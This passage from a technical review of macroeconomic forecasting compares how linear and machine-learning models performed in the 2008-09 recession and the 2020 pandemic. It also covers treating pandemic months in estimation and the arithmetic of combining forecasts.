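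| Producer prices: random forest with moving averages | 1.14 | 0.55 | 1.10 |

In 2020 the lasso's squared error was 17 times the autoregression's, and ridge's was 59 times. For forecasts three months ahead, the ratio for ridge with moving averages reached 317. The researchers attribute these errors to training data that contained only one recession, in which activity and housing costs fell together. When activity collapsed again, the models therefore forecast a similar path. An economist would have known that this link was peculiar to 2008-09, but the models could not have learned that from the data.

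Interest rates may also have played a part. The housing component includes mortgage interest, which fell steeply when the Bank of England cut its rate from 5% to 0.5% in 2008-09. In early 2020 the rate was 0.75%, so there was little left to cut.

The ratios make the lasso's 2020 forecasts look worse than they were, because the autoregression was unusually accurate that year. Over the whole test the lasso was still far more accurate, with a ratio of 0.41. That implies that 2020 supplied only about 0.5% of the autoregression's total squared error, although it made up 7% of the months. The lasso's RMSE in 2020 was therefore about twice its earlier level, while the autoregression's fell to about a quarter of its earlier level.

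That score comes almost entirely from the first crisis. In 2011-20 the lasso's ratio was 2.28. The macroeconomic forest's ratio was about 0.30 in both 2011-19 and 2011-20, even though it was 0.54 in 2020, so 2020 can account for at most about 4% of the autoregression's squared error in those ten years. The lasso's ratio must therefore have been at least 1.6 in 2011-19. The lasso was more accurate than the autoregression in 2008-10, but less accurate in the nine quieter years that followed and in 2020. The 2008-19 ranking does not show this because more than four fifths of the autoregression's squared error over the whole test fell in the first three years.

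Only the two macroeconomic forests without factors beat the autoregression for housing costs in 2020. Their equations use only past housing costs, so falling activity did not pull the forecast down directly. The long-run average in the six-lag version also shifts permanently after 2008. With two factors in the equation, the same type of forest was still affected by the misleading link between activity and housing costs, despite its flexibility. Its ratio was 5.91 in 2011-2020, and 59.67 two months ahead.

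### Producer prices

The random forest with moving averages was the best model for producer prices in 2020, with a ratio of 0.55. The moving averages reduced the forest's error by 36%. It forecast almost as deep a fall in the spring as the linear models, but did not forecast another large fall in September and October. Its most important input was the average change in oil prices over six months, while the plain forest relied on the latest month's change. Oil prices swing a lot from month to month, and a change that lasts half a year is more likely to reach factory prices.

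For producer prices, 2020 was not an extreme year. By the same calculation as for housing costs, it accounted for about 7% of the autoregression's squared error, in line with its share of the months. The forest's limited range did no harm in these conditions, but its gain in 2020 was too small a part of the total to change the overall ranking, in which the elastic net stayed ahead.

### Values never seen and relationships that break

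The four cases involve two problems. In some, such as hours, the old relationship still holds but the values lie outside the range of past data, while in others, such as activity and housing costs, the relationship itself has changed. A small example shows why the two problems worsen the forecasts of different models.

Suppose that in 120 calm months an activity index varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and has no connection with housing costs. Then comes one recession of 12 months, in which the index is at -5 and housing costs fall by 2% a month. A least-squares line through all 132 months has a slope of 0.28. The recession has produced the whole slope, although it makes up only 9% of the data. Now a pandemic pushes the index to -20:

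| | Forecast | Error if housing costs do not change | Error if they follow the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on activity | -5.6 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Tree with the recession months in one leaf | -2.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Forecast from past housing costs only | about 0 | about 0 | about 5.6 |

Forests, narrow kernels and models that react slowly do worse when values fall outside anything in the training data. When the relationship between the indicators and the target breaks, the models that suffer are those that use many indicators and extrapolate their effects linearly, including forests with factors in their leaves. A plain forest has some protection because its error cannot exceed the distance between the actual outcome and the past outcome farthest from it. An autoregression is the safest model when links between series break, but it fails when the target's own average level shifts.

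A model trained on a single crisis cannot learn which features of that crisis are common to others. Cross-validation does not solve this, because a setting can score well just by fitting that one recession. A forecaster can add judgement about the cause of a shock, as an economist could have done for housing costs in 2020.

### Keeping, dropping or down-weighting the pandemic months

To see how much the pandemic months can distort later forecasts, take the example above and suppose the pandemic lasted two months, with the index at -20 and housing costs unchanged. If the next recession is an ordinary one with the index at -5, the regression's forecast depends on how the researcher treats those two months:

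| | Slope | Forecast for the next recession |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them as ordinary data | 0.09 | -0.6 |
| Drop them | 0.28 | -1.4 |
| Keep them with 1/400 of the normal weight | 0.28 | -1.4 |

Two of the 134 months reduce the slope by two thirds, because extreme inputs strongly influence a least-squares fit. Dropping them restores the relationship seen in 2008-09, which is an improvement only if the next recession resembles that one.

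Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, derive the weights from the data. A vector autoregression (VAR) is a system in which each series depends on the past values of all of them. They add a factor $s_t$ that scales the size of the shocks:

$$y_t = c + B_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + B_p y_{t-p} + s_t\varepsilon_t$$

The factor equals 1 before March 2020. Dividing the equation by $s_t$ gives an ordinary regression in which each month has a weight of $1/s_t^2$. With monthly US data from December 1988 to May 2020, the estimated factor is about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May, so April 2020 has a weight of about 1/4,900. Setting $s_t=1$ would treat these months as ordinary data, and making $s_t$ infinite would drop them.

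When Lenza and Primiceri treated the three months like any other data, the estimated effects of a rise in unemployment grew explosively. Dropping the months gave nearly the same effects as their own method, but they judged the resulting forecast ranges for consumption, employment and prices too narrow, because a model estimated without the pandemic months assumes that future shocks will be of normal size. Their method instead lets the excess size of the shocks shrink by a fifth each month, an assumption they could not yet check. Shocks 20 times the normal size in May would still be about five times the normal size in December 2020.

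Lenza and Primiceri's data ended in May 2020, so they could not compare these ranges with outcomes. They first wrote that dropping the pandemic months "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote only that it may do so.

Schorfheide and Song did compare forecasts with outcomes, using a model that combines eleven monthly and quarterly US series. In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2020), they found that estimates based on data to the end of 2019 gave more stable forecasts than estimates that included the newest months. In the version published in 2024, the model estimated without the crisis months forecast the second quarter of 2020 poorly, but its later forecasts were about as accurate as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly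 survey of US economists. The forecasts still start from the latest data, including the months left out of estimation. In 2020 this made the outlook quite pessimistic, because the model treated the fall in activity as long-lasting.

Another option is to give each extreme month its own dummy variable, which is 1 in that month and 0 otherwise. An unrestricted dummy absorbs everything unusual about the month, so including one amounts to dropping the month. In *Pandemic Priors*, Cascaldi-Garcia limits how much the dummies can absorb and uses the data to choose the limit. The best choice removed most but not all of the pandemic's influence.

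The pandemic can also change the factors in a factor model. In the UK study, a standard criterion selected two factors from 2009 to 2015, four from then until 2020, and between seven and nine once the pandemic began. *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (Ng, 2021) uses indicators of the epidemic to remove its effects from each series before estimating the factors. Adding those indicators to a VAR as controls also recovered responses similar to those from before the pandemic. However, *Time Series Estimation of the Dynamic Effects of Disaster-Type Shock* (2021) argues that removing the epidemic's effects first assumes that the economy does not affect the epidemic, and proposes including the epidemic as a variable in the system instead.

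There is less evidence on the harm from leaving the months in, but it supports the same conclusion. *Forecasting Company Fundamentals* (2024) compared forecasts for company accounts and found that errors stayed high after the pandemic period, partly because models had learned from data that no longer resembled current conditions. Dropping the months can make little difference if the estimation method already limits the influence of extreme errors. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), which tests language models on current US data, uses such a method for its scoring. Removing March to December 2020, 5.6% of the sample, changed the sign of only one of 16 coefficients and left the main results the same.

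Whether a model should react to a crisis depends on how long the crisis's effects last. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) builds forecast ranges from quantiles of past annual errors, which respond little to a single extreme year. This helped for GDP growth, where moderate errors followed the huge one of 2020, but it left the inflation ranges too narrow after 2022. A researcher who drops crisis data or gives it less weight is in effect assuming that the crisis was temporary.

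Some researchers instead give unusual episodes more weight. For the inflation surge of 2021, *Who Saw It Coming?* weights past months by how closely their economic conditions resemble the present, so the oil shocks of the 1970s count heavily despite their age. The lasso in effect gave heavy weight to 2008-09 when it forecast UK housing costs in 2020, and its forecast was wrong.

Dropping pandemic months from the test data is a separate decision from dropping them from the training data. *MACROCAST* (2026), which compares forecasting models on US data, leaves out forecasts for January to June 2020 so that they do not distort the accuracy figures. This gives a fairer picture of normal performance, but it removes the months in which the UK rankings changed most.

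### Evidence from later shocks

Detailed price data helped to forecast UK inflation after 2020. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Gao, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) describes the distribution of individual price changes with a large set of variables and feeds them to boosted trees. These forecasts did not beat a benchmark based on past inflation alone before 2020, but they did in the volatile period that followed. A combined forecast, which uses the trees only when they have been performing well, was about as accurate as the benchmark before 2020 and more accurate at every horizon afterwards. These preliminary results fit the idea that extra data are useful mainly after large shocks, but extra data made forecasts of housing costs in 2020 much worse. One possible reason for the difference is that individual prices are part of inflation itself, while the lasso relied on a link between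 housing costs and the rest of the economy.

Pretrained time-series models might reduce the problem of having only one past crisis to learn from, because they train on many series instead of one country's history. The evidence is mixed. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) tested several on US data for January 2020 to December 2022. All models became less accurate than before the pandemic and struggled to beat the benchmark. Only two of the pretrained models, Moirai and Chronos, came close to a factor model and a Bayesian VAR. The same two models held up best in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), which covers GDP from early 2020 to late 2022. Errors doubled in some cases, and a forecast that repeats the last value fell to the bottom of the ranking.

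The pretrained models in the 2024 comparison were trained on data that include the pandemic, which makes these tests easier than real forecasting. Good results for 2020-22 may partly reflect data that no forecaster had at the time.

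## Which economic conditions favoured nonlinear models in the United States

The UK results for 2020 rest on one shock and at most eleven months of forecasts. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, tests US forecasts over 38 years and five recessions, long enough to connect a model's accuracy with the state of the economy. It found that nonlinear models improved accuracy most when uncertainty was high, credit was tight or house prices were falling. But their average gain was larger in expansions than in recessions, and in recessions a linear factor model gave the best forecasts of industrial production one, three and nine months ahead.

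### Changing one feature at a time

The data are 134 monthly US series that start in 1960. The models forecast industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices, housing starts and the term spread (the ten-year Treasury yield minus the Federal Reserve's overnight rate) 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months ahead. The forecasts cover the 456 months from January 1980 to December 2017. The researchers re-estimated the models on an expanding window and reselected their settings every two years.

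The researchers started from an autoregression and a factor model and changed one feature at a time. Ranking the 46 models would not explain why one beats another, because two models usually differ in several ways at once. To measure the value of nonlinearity, the researchers replaced the linear equation with kernel ridge regression or a random forest and kept the same inputs. They varied the penalty, the method of choosing settings and the training loss function in the same way.

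Each forecast receives a score that puts all targets on a common scale:

$$R^2_{t,h,v,m}=1-\frac{e^2_{t,h,v,m}}{\frac1T\sum_{t}(y_{v,t+h}-\bar y_{v,h})^2}$$

Here $e$ is the error of model $m$ for series $v$ at horizon $h$, and the denominator is the variance of the target over the whole test. If that variance is 4 and the linear model misses by 3 while the kernel model misses by 2, the scores are -1.25 and 0, and the kernel model gains 125 points in that month. (Single months can produce very large numbers, so only averages are informative.) The average gain comes from a regression on pairs or groups of models that differ only in the feature under study:

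$$R^2_{t,h,v,m}=\alpha\,D_m+\phi_{t,v,h}+u_{t,h,v,m}$$

$D_m$ is 1 if the model has the feature and 0 otherwise. The term $\phi$ has a separate value for every combination of date, series and horizon, so it absorbs how hard each forecast was for all the models. This leaves $\alpha$ as the average gain from the feature.

Nonlinearity raised the score by up to 23 points. It helped more at longer horizons and more dependably when the inputs included factors. When the only inputs were the target's own past values, random forests made forecasts of unemployment, the term spread and housing starts less accurate. Replacing the factors with penalised regression did not help on average, and methods that select a few indicators, such as the lasso, lowered the score by up to 20 points.

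### Gains rose with uncertainty and financial stress

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues then let the gain from nonlinearity depend on economic conditions in the month the forecast was made. The table shows how much the gain changes, in points of $R^2$, when a condition is one standard deviation higher, for horizons of 9 to 24 months. Figures in brackets are not significant at the 5% level.

| | All models, 1980-2017 | Models with factors, 1980-2017 | All models, last 20 years |
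|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 9.0 | 13.5 | 19.9 |
| Macroeconomic uncertainty | +18.0 | +34.9 | +9.7 |
| Tightness of financial conditions | +7.2 | +6.8 | +20.3 |
| House-price growth | -9.7 | -11.6 | (-1.2) |
| Unemployment rate | (+0.8) | +5.7 | +8.5 |
| One-year interest rate | -14.2 | -17.3 | (+2.1) |

The uncertainty index measures how unpredictable a large set of economic series has become. For models with factors, its coefficient is so large that the linear version is expected to do better when uncertainty is more than about 0.4 standard deviations below its average (13.5 divided by 34.9) and the other conditions are average. For the last 20 years, the same calculation gives a threshold of two standard deviations below average, so a loss from using the nonlinear version would have been rare.

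Part of the pattern arises because the score has the same denominator every month, while all models' errors grow in turbulent times. Suppose a nonlinear model's mean squared error is always 10% below the linear model's, and the target's variance is 1. If the linear model's mean squared error is 0.5 in calm months and 3 in turbulent ones, the nonlinear model's gain in the score is 5 points in calm months and 30 in turbulent ones, although the relative improvement is identical. The regressions therefore show when nonlinear models reduce squared error the most in absolute terms, not when they have the largest percentage advantage.

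The separate effects of the conditions are also uncertain. The last 20 years include the largest fall in US house prices, yet the house-price effect nearly vanishes in that period while the effect of financial conditions triples. House prices fell as credit tightened in 2007-09, so their effects cannot be separated using that crisis alone. The researchers advise giving nonlinear models more weight when uncertainty is high, credit is tight or a housing bubble bursts. Their regressions use between 68,400 and 228,000 observations, but the evidence for this advice comes from a small number of episodes.

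### Why the gain was larger in expansions

The study classifies uncertainty by the month when the forecast was made and recession by the month being forecast. The last recession in the sample ran from January 2008 to June 2009, so all the 12-month forecasts for it were made between January 2007 and June 2008, before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. The 12-month forecasts made during the panic of late 2008 were for late 2009, when the economy was growing again, so they count as forecasts made under high uncertainty but for an expansion. Uncertainty can also be high outside recessions, and house prices kept falling after the recession ended.

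The gain from nonlinearity also depends on how well the linear model does. The study gives RMSEs relative to an autoregression for the full test and for recessions. With 56 of the 456 months in recession, the formula that combined the crisis and other quarters for China can be reversed to give approximate figures for the remaining months. These are the results for industrial production, with factors as inputs and settings chosen by K-fold cross-validation:

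| | 1 month, recession | 1 month, other | 3 months, recession | 3 months, other | 9 months, recession | 9 months, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear factor model | 0.79 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 1.21 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 0.85 | 1.09 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.04 |

When forecasting one month ahead, the linear factor model and the kernel model change places between recessions and other months. The linear model is 21% better than the autoregression in recessions and no better outside them, while the kernel model is useful only outside them. At nine months, the three models are about equally good in recessions, but the linear model is much worse than the autoregression in other months. More than nine tenths of the kernel model's overall advantage over the linear model at this horizon comes from those other months.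 The average gain from nonlinearity is therefore larger in expansions mainly because the linear model does badly there.

A likely reason is that recessions dominate the estimation of the linear model. They make up about 12% of the months but between a third and three fifths of the autoregression's squared error at these horizons. A linear equation fitted to such data captures how strongly output reacts to the factors in a slump and applies the same reaction in calm years, when it is too strong. Consistent with this, the coefficients in Goulet Coulombe's macroeconomic forests rose before recessions. A kernel model can react weakly to small changes in the factors, but in a deep recession its forecast may fall back towards the average, which would explain its poor result at one month.

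The same reversal occurs in forecasts of inflation nine months ahead. A factor model with a ridge penalty had a relative RMSE of 0.74 in recessions and about 1.14 in other months. For kernel ridge regression on past inflation alone, the figures were 0.92 and about 0.79.

In recessions, random forests forecast unemployment best at every horizon from nine months up, with relative RMSEs between 0.71 and 0.72. Linear models were best at one and three months (0.69 and 0.64). With 46 models compared over five recessions, some of these models came first by luck.

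### Settings chosen on recent years

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared K-fold cross-validation with a version that tests each candidate setting only on the most recent 25% of the training data. The version using recent data gave the worst results, on average, of the methods they tried. For industrial production, unemployment and the term spread, its losses came mostly from recessions at every horizon.

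For a model tuned in January 2008 on data that start in 1960, the most recent quarter of the sample covers 1996 to 2007. Only eight of those 144 months were in recession, and that recession was mild, so tuning on them would select settings that suit long expansions. Five-fold cross-validation tests the settings on the whole period, which contains seven recessions. In this study, smaller models tended to do better in expansions and larger ones in recessions, so settings fitted to one state can be wrong when the economy enters the other.

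The results for the autoregressions support the same conclusion. In recessions, K-fold cross-validation and the Akaike information criterion (AIC) both scored about 3 points better than the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The AIC and BIC both trade off a model's fit against its number of coefficients, but the AIC penalises extra coefficients less and so selects larger models. In the factor models, no method of choosing settings differed significantly from the BIC in recessions. These effects are small compared with the gains from nonlinearity.

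The best recession forecasts of industrial production at three and nine months came from factor models tuned on recent data. Their relative RMSEs were 0.70 and 0.77, compared with 0.81 and 0.84 under K-fold cross-validation. The same models did worse outside recessions, with relative RMSEs of about 1.2 at both horizons. Tuning on recent data makes hyperparameter choices more volatile, and in this case the choices happened to suit recessions.

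### A loss function that plays down large errors

Support vector regression differs from ridge regression in the errors it tries to minimise. It ignores errors smaller than a threshold $\bar\epsilon$ and counts larger ones in proportion to their size:

$$P(e)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } |e|\le\bar\epsilon\\ |e|-\bar\epsilon & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under squared loss, an error of 5 influences the estimates ten times as strongly as an error of 0.5. Support vector regression instead uses a loss that gives all errors beyond a threshold the same influence. Papers on financial and economic forecasting had reported good results with this method, but it normally combines the loss with a kernel, so it was unclear which of the two was responsible. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues separated their effects by comparing kernel support vector regression with kernel ridge regression, which has the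 same kernel but uses squared loss, and linear support vector regression with the factor model.

The alternative loss made forecasts worse on average, mostly because of recessions. In recessions, the linear version had a relative RMSE of 1.13 for industrial production one month ahead, against 0.79 for the factor model. Nine months ahead, it was more accurate than the factor model, with 0.78 against 0.84. In expansions, the linear version was more accurate than the factor model for unemployment and the term spread.

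Support vector regression can make larger errors than squared loss in recessions, as a small example shows. Suppose that in ten past months with weak indicators, output stayed flat six times and fell by 5% four times. Minimizing squared loss gives a forecast of -2%, the mean. Support vector regression with a threshold of 0.5 gives -0.5%, because the six flat months outnumber the four bad ones and the size of the falls does not matter. When output stays flat, the support vector forecast misses by 0.5 points and the mean by 2. When output falls, the support vector forecast misses by 4.5 points and the mean by 3. The average squared error is 8.25 for the support vector forecast and 6 for the mean.

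In this example, the support vector forecast would have the lower average absolute error (2.1 against 2.4). In the US study it did worse on absolute errors too, so the example cannot fully explain the result. Support vector regression is harder to compute and has one more setting to choose, which may have added to its errors.

### A random forest and the Great Recession

Nyman and Ormerod (2020), in *Understanding the Great Recession Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, tested whether a random forest could have forecast the recession of 2008-09 a year ahead. They used four indicators: the three-month Treasury bill rate, the change in share prices, and the debts of households and of non-financial companies relative to GDP. The training data start in 1970, and the forecasts cover 1990 to 2010. They left the program's settings at their defaults and averaged 100 forests of 500 trees. The target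 is quarterly GDP growth at an annual rate, as officially estimated soon after the quarter:

| | Outcome | Forecast four quarters earlier | Spread of the trees' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 Q1 | 0.96 | 2.33 | 2.08 |
| 2008 Q2 | 2.83 | 2.02 | 1.91 |
| 2008 Q3 | -0.51 | 2.49 | 1.54 |
| 2008 Q4 | -6.34 | 1.17 | 1.68 |
| 2009 Q1 | -5.49 | -2.54 | 4.35 |
| 2009 Q2 | -0.74 | -3.10 | 4.54 |
| 2009 Q3 | 2.24 | -2.46 | 3.69 |
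| 2009 Q4 | 5.55 | 1.34 | 5.08 |

The forest forecast a recession, but about two quarters late and too mild. It missed the worst quarter by 7.5 points and still forecast a contraction after growth had returned. Over these eight quarters its RMSE was 3.9, compared with 4.7 for a constant forecast of 2.5%, and all of that advantage comes from the first quarter of 2009. The forest gave no false alarms, but for the recessions of 1990-91 and 2001 it forecast only a slowdown, again slightly late, and no fall in output.

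The spread in the last column is the standard deviation of the individual trees' forecasts, which could serve as a warning signal. It averaged 1.8 before 2008 and rose to more than 4 for early 2009, but it was 1.7 for the last quarter of 2008, so it gave no warning of the largest forecast error.

The forest's forecasts explain 24% of the variation in actual growth over 1990-2010 in a regression of growth on the forecasts. Least squares on the same indicators explains about 3%, and the average forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters explains none at this horizon. Nyman and Ormerod conclude that the relationship is strongly nonlinear, especially at turning points. Private debt seems to matter most, since leaving out both debt ratios reduces the 24% to 12%. In a similar British test, the forest explained 29% and least squares 9%. The British results agree with the US evidence that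 nonlinear models gain when credit is tight.

There are two reasons to be cautious about Nyman and Ormerod's result. First, they chose the indicators from theory and did not search for the best set, but they did so after 2008, when it was widely known that private debt had been central to the crisis. The OECD's study of the Great Recession noted that the financial indicators were hard to identify in advance. Second, the linear model they compared with the random forest was weak, because it had only the same few indicators. With factors from 248 quarterly series, the linear factor model of Goulet Coulombe and colleagues had a relative RMSE of 0.70 for GDP four quarters ahead in recessions, slightly better than the 0.74 of a random forest on the same factors. Their target was average growth over the four quarters, so the comparison with Nyman and Ormerod is indirect, but it suggests that a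 linear model with many indicators can capture much of what the forest found in a few.

### A transformer that gained only in the pandemic

Rankings do not always reverse. *Multi-Country and Multi-Horizon GDP Forecasting Using Temporal Fusion Transformers* (2023), a preprint, compares an ARIMA model, which forecasts from past values and past errors, with a transformer, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each past quarter. The transformer is trained on 25 OECD countries together, with indicators such as private debt, world trade and commodity prices, and forecasts GDP growth one to four quarters ahead from early 2009 to the third quarter of 2021. For growth over four quarters, the ARIMA model's RMSE was 188% higher than the transformer's, averaged over ten selected countries.

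Nearly all of this gap arose during the pandemic. In the other periods the transformer was only slightly more accurate, so neither state of the economy favoured the ARIMA model. One quarter ahead, the transformer's advantage was not statistically significant. Four quarters ahead, the ARIMA model's RMSE was 120% above the threshold for significance, but its mean absolute error was only 26% above it, a difference that arises when a few very large errors determine the result.

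Those errors may reflect the benchmark's weakness more than the transformer's skill. Four-quarter forecasts for 2020 used data from 2019, which contained no sign of a pandemic. Only the forecasts for 2021 could use pandemic data, and a simple model that starts from the collapse of spring 2020 can badly misforecast the rebound. The transformer also used outside indicators, while the ARIMA model used only past growth, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the extra data. The test begins in the first quarter of 2009, so it misses the start of the 2008 crash, and it includes no factor model or other machine-learning method.

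### When a neural network matches a linear model

The central finding of the 2020 US study, that nonlinearity matters most, is disputed. Chi and colleagues forecast the monthly change in US unemployment from 130 series, using a neural network with up to two hidden layers. One setting controls how nonlinear the network is, and at one extreme the network becomes an ordinary linear model. They chose all settings using forecasts for 1980-1999, then kept them fixed for the test from 2000 onwards.

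They also forecast the whole range of outcomes instead of a single number. The forecast for the 95% quantile is a value that unemployment changes should exceed only 5% of the time, so it describes the risk of a steep rise. To estimate the quantile $\tau$, the model minimises the quantile loss

$$L_\tau(y,q)=\tau\max(y-q,0)+(1-\tau)\max(q-y,0)$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $q$ the forecast. For $\tau=0.95$, an outcome above the forecast costs 19 times as much as one equally far below it, which pushes the forecast up until few outcomes exceed it. The table shows the loss in the test period relative to a constant forecast based on past unemployment changes. Strong shrinkage here means that the penalty reduces the variance of the model's fitted values to about a fifth of what it would be without one.

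| | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, strong shrinkage | -6% | -6% | -29% |
| Linear model, strong shrinkage | -6% | -7% | -28% |
| Neural network, no shrinkage | +82% | +50% | +30% |
| Linear model, no shrinkage | +73% | +13% | +28% |

The linear model and the network forecast equally well when both have a penalty, and both do worse than a constant when they do not. The indicators are of little help in predicting the typical month or the chance of a sharp fall in unemployment, but they help a good deal in predicting the risk of a sharp rise. Two models with nearly equal average errors can therefore differ greatly in how well they predict a downturn, and ranking them by RMSE would not show this. Chi and colleagues do not report results for recessions separately, so the table does not show whether the network and the linear model also perform equally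 well then.

The two US studies agree that linear and nonlinear models forecast about equally well one month ahead. For unemployment, the linear factor model, random forest and kernel model of Goulet Coulombe and colleagues all had relative RMSEs of 0.93 or 0.94 at that horizon. The studies disagree at one year. The factor model scored 0.93 and the two nonlinear models 0.85 and 0.82, whereas Chi and colleagues report that their network and linear model gave nearly identical forecasts, though they show this only in a chart. Their networks had at most eight units per layer, and they describe their exercise as simplified and without significant nonlinearities. Forests and kernels may capture patterns that a small, heavily penalised network misses. The factor model may also have been a weaker benchmark than the penalised linear model. Neither study includes the other's models, so the reason for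 the disagreement remains open.

The two studies also seem to disagree about loss functions, probably because their test periods differ. Chi and colleagues found that forecasts trained with the quantile loss remained plausible after the start of the pandemic, while those trained with squared loss became erratic. The quantile loss for the median is half the absolute error, so it gives large errors less weight than squared loss does. Support vector regression does much the same, and this made forecasts worse in the 2020 study. That study's test period ends in 2017, and its largest errors came from recessions that resembled earlier ones, so a model that discounted those errors lost useful information. The errors of spring 2020 were far larger and had a cause that was unlikely to recur, so giving them full weight in training distorted later forecasts. The pandemic evidence is again a chart, which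 labels the squared-loss forecast as ordinary least squares. If that model had no penalty, the lack of shrinkage could explain part of its erratic behaviour.

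## Combining models, switching between them, and professional forecasters

If the best model changes with the state of the economy, a forecaster can combine several models or switch between them. Averaging works well in ordinary times but helps little when all the models miss in the same direction. Giving more weight to models that have recently been more accurate, or switching models when a crisis begins, could do better, but only if the forecaster makes the change in time.

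### Why an average can beat both of its parts

Suppose growth turns out to be 5% and two models forecast 4% and 7%. Their errors are 1 and -2. The average forecast is 5.5%, and its error of -0.5 is smaller than either. In any single quarter the squared error of the average is

$$\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{e_1^2+e_2^2}{2}-\left(\frac{e_1-e_2}{2}\right)^2$$

which here is 2.5 − 2.25 = 0.25. The last term depends only on how far apart the forecasts are, so disagreement between models makes the average more accurate relative to its parts. To beat the better model as well, the two errors must have opposite signs, and the larger must be less than three times the smaller.

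Now suppose growth falls to -7% while the models forecast 3% and 5%. The errors are -10 and -12, and the average misses by 11. When both models miss in the same direction, the average's error lies between theirs, so it cannot beat the better model. In the Chinese study by Yang and colleagues, growth in early 2009, early 2020 and spring 2022 was near the bottom of the range of model forecasts, so most errors had the same sign.

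Over many quarters, the result depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the errors. If the models have RMSEs $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and are right on average, the mean squared error of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{4}$$

If two models have RMSEs of 1 and 1.2, the simple average of their forecasts beats the better model when the correlation between their errors is below 0.65. If the weaker model's RMSE is 1.5, the correlation must be below 0.25.

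Averaging more models does not remove an error that they share. If each model's error is the sum of a shared part with mean square $C$ and an independent part with mean square $U$, the average of $N$ models has a mean squared error of $C+U/N$. For example, if $C=0.25$ and $U=0.75$ in calm times, one model has an RMSE of 1 and the average of ten has an RMSE of 0.57. If a crisis raises $C$ to 16 and $U$ stays the same, the RMSEs are 4.09 and 4.01. Averaging ten models therefore reduces the RMSE by 43% in calm times and by 2% in the crisis.

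In *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than 50 years of research, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) note that combined models would ideally err on opposite sides of the outcome, but rarely do because most learn from overlapping data with similar methods. A forest and a linear model are a promising pair because, when inputs are extreme, the forest tends to forecast too little change and the linear model sometimes forecasts too much, as the linear model did for UK employment in 2020.

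### Mean, median and estimated weights

The median ignores a single wild forecast. If four models forecast growth of 4.8, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.3% and a linear model forecasts 25% because of a lockdown a year earlier, the mean is 9.0% and the median 5.1%. But the mean can be more accurate when the outlier is right. If four models forecast between 3 and 4.5%, a fifth forecasts -5% and the outcome is -7%, the mean is 2% and the median 3.5%. Wang and colleagues find little agreement on which is better in general. In the Chinese study, the median had a lower RMSE than the mean for the factor-based models in 2020-22 (1.53 against 1.91) but a higher one for the direct models (2.35 against 2.16).

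In theory, a weighted average should beat both. Bates and Granger derived the best weights in 1969. For two models, the weight on the first is

$$w_1=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

If two models have RMSEs of 1 and 1.2 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best combination puts a weight of 0.68 on the better model and has an RMSE of 0.93. Equal weights do almost as well, at 0.95. But the forecaster has to estimate the correlation from past errors. If the estimate is 0.9 when the true value is 0.5, the weights become 1.29 and -0.29 and the RMSE rises to 1.15, worse than the simple average or the better model alone.

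This asymmetry helps explain why simple averages often beat elaborate weighting schemes, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues report that weights that ignore correlations usually do better than weights that try to use them, because the correlations are hard to estimate. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights must differ by a surprising amount before the difference in accuracy can be distinguished from the variability of the underlying models. Crises make the problem worse. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites a result by Hendry and Clements that weights meant to be optimal can do worse than the simple average when all the models are misspecified and the indicators undergo breaks.

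Simple averages do well with human forecasts too. In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested many weighting schemes on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Few schemes beat the simple average for GDP growth and unemployment, though the evidence in favour of weighting was stronger for inflation.

### Weights that arrive late

A common compromise is to weight each model by the inverse of its recent losses. Suppose model A loses 1 a quarter in calm times and 16 in a crisis, while model B loses 2 and 4. The weights depend on the summed losses of the last four quarters. Before the crisis the sums are 4 and 8, so A has a weight of 2/3. A crisis of four quarters then changes the weights as follows:

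| Quarter | Loss of A | Loss of B | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis, 1st | 16 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Crisis, 2nd | 16 | 4 | 0.34 |
| Crisis, 3rd | 16 | 4 | 0.26 |
| Crisis, 4th | 16 | 4 | 0.22 |
| Calm, 1st | 1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Calm, 2nd | 1 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Calm, 3rd | 1 | 2 | 0.26 |
| Calm, 4th | 1 | 2 | 0.34 |
| Calm, 5th | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |

Model A has most of the weight when the crisis begins and 1/5 when it ends, just as it becomes the better model again. It takes a full year of calm to regain its old weight.

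Adaptive weights can still do better than fixed ones, even when they adjust late, if the crisis lasts long enough. Suppose losses are squared errors and the two models miss in the same direction during the crisis but independently in calm times. Over a four-quarter crisis and the four quarters after it, the expected total loss is 35.4 with adaptive weights and 39 with equal weights. Over a one-quarter crisis and the four quarters after it, the totals are 15.0 and 12.0, so equal weights have the lower loss. In this example, adaptive weights do better only if the crisis lasts at least three quarters.

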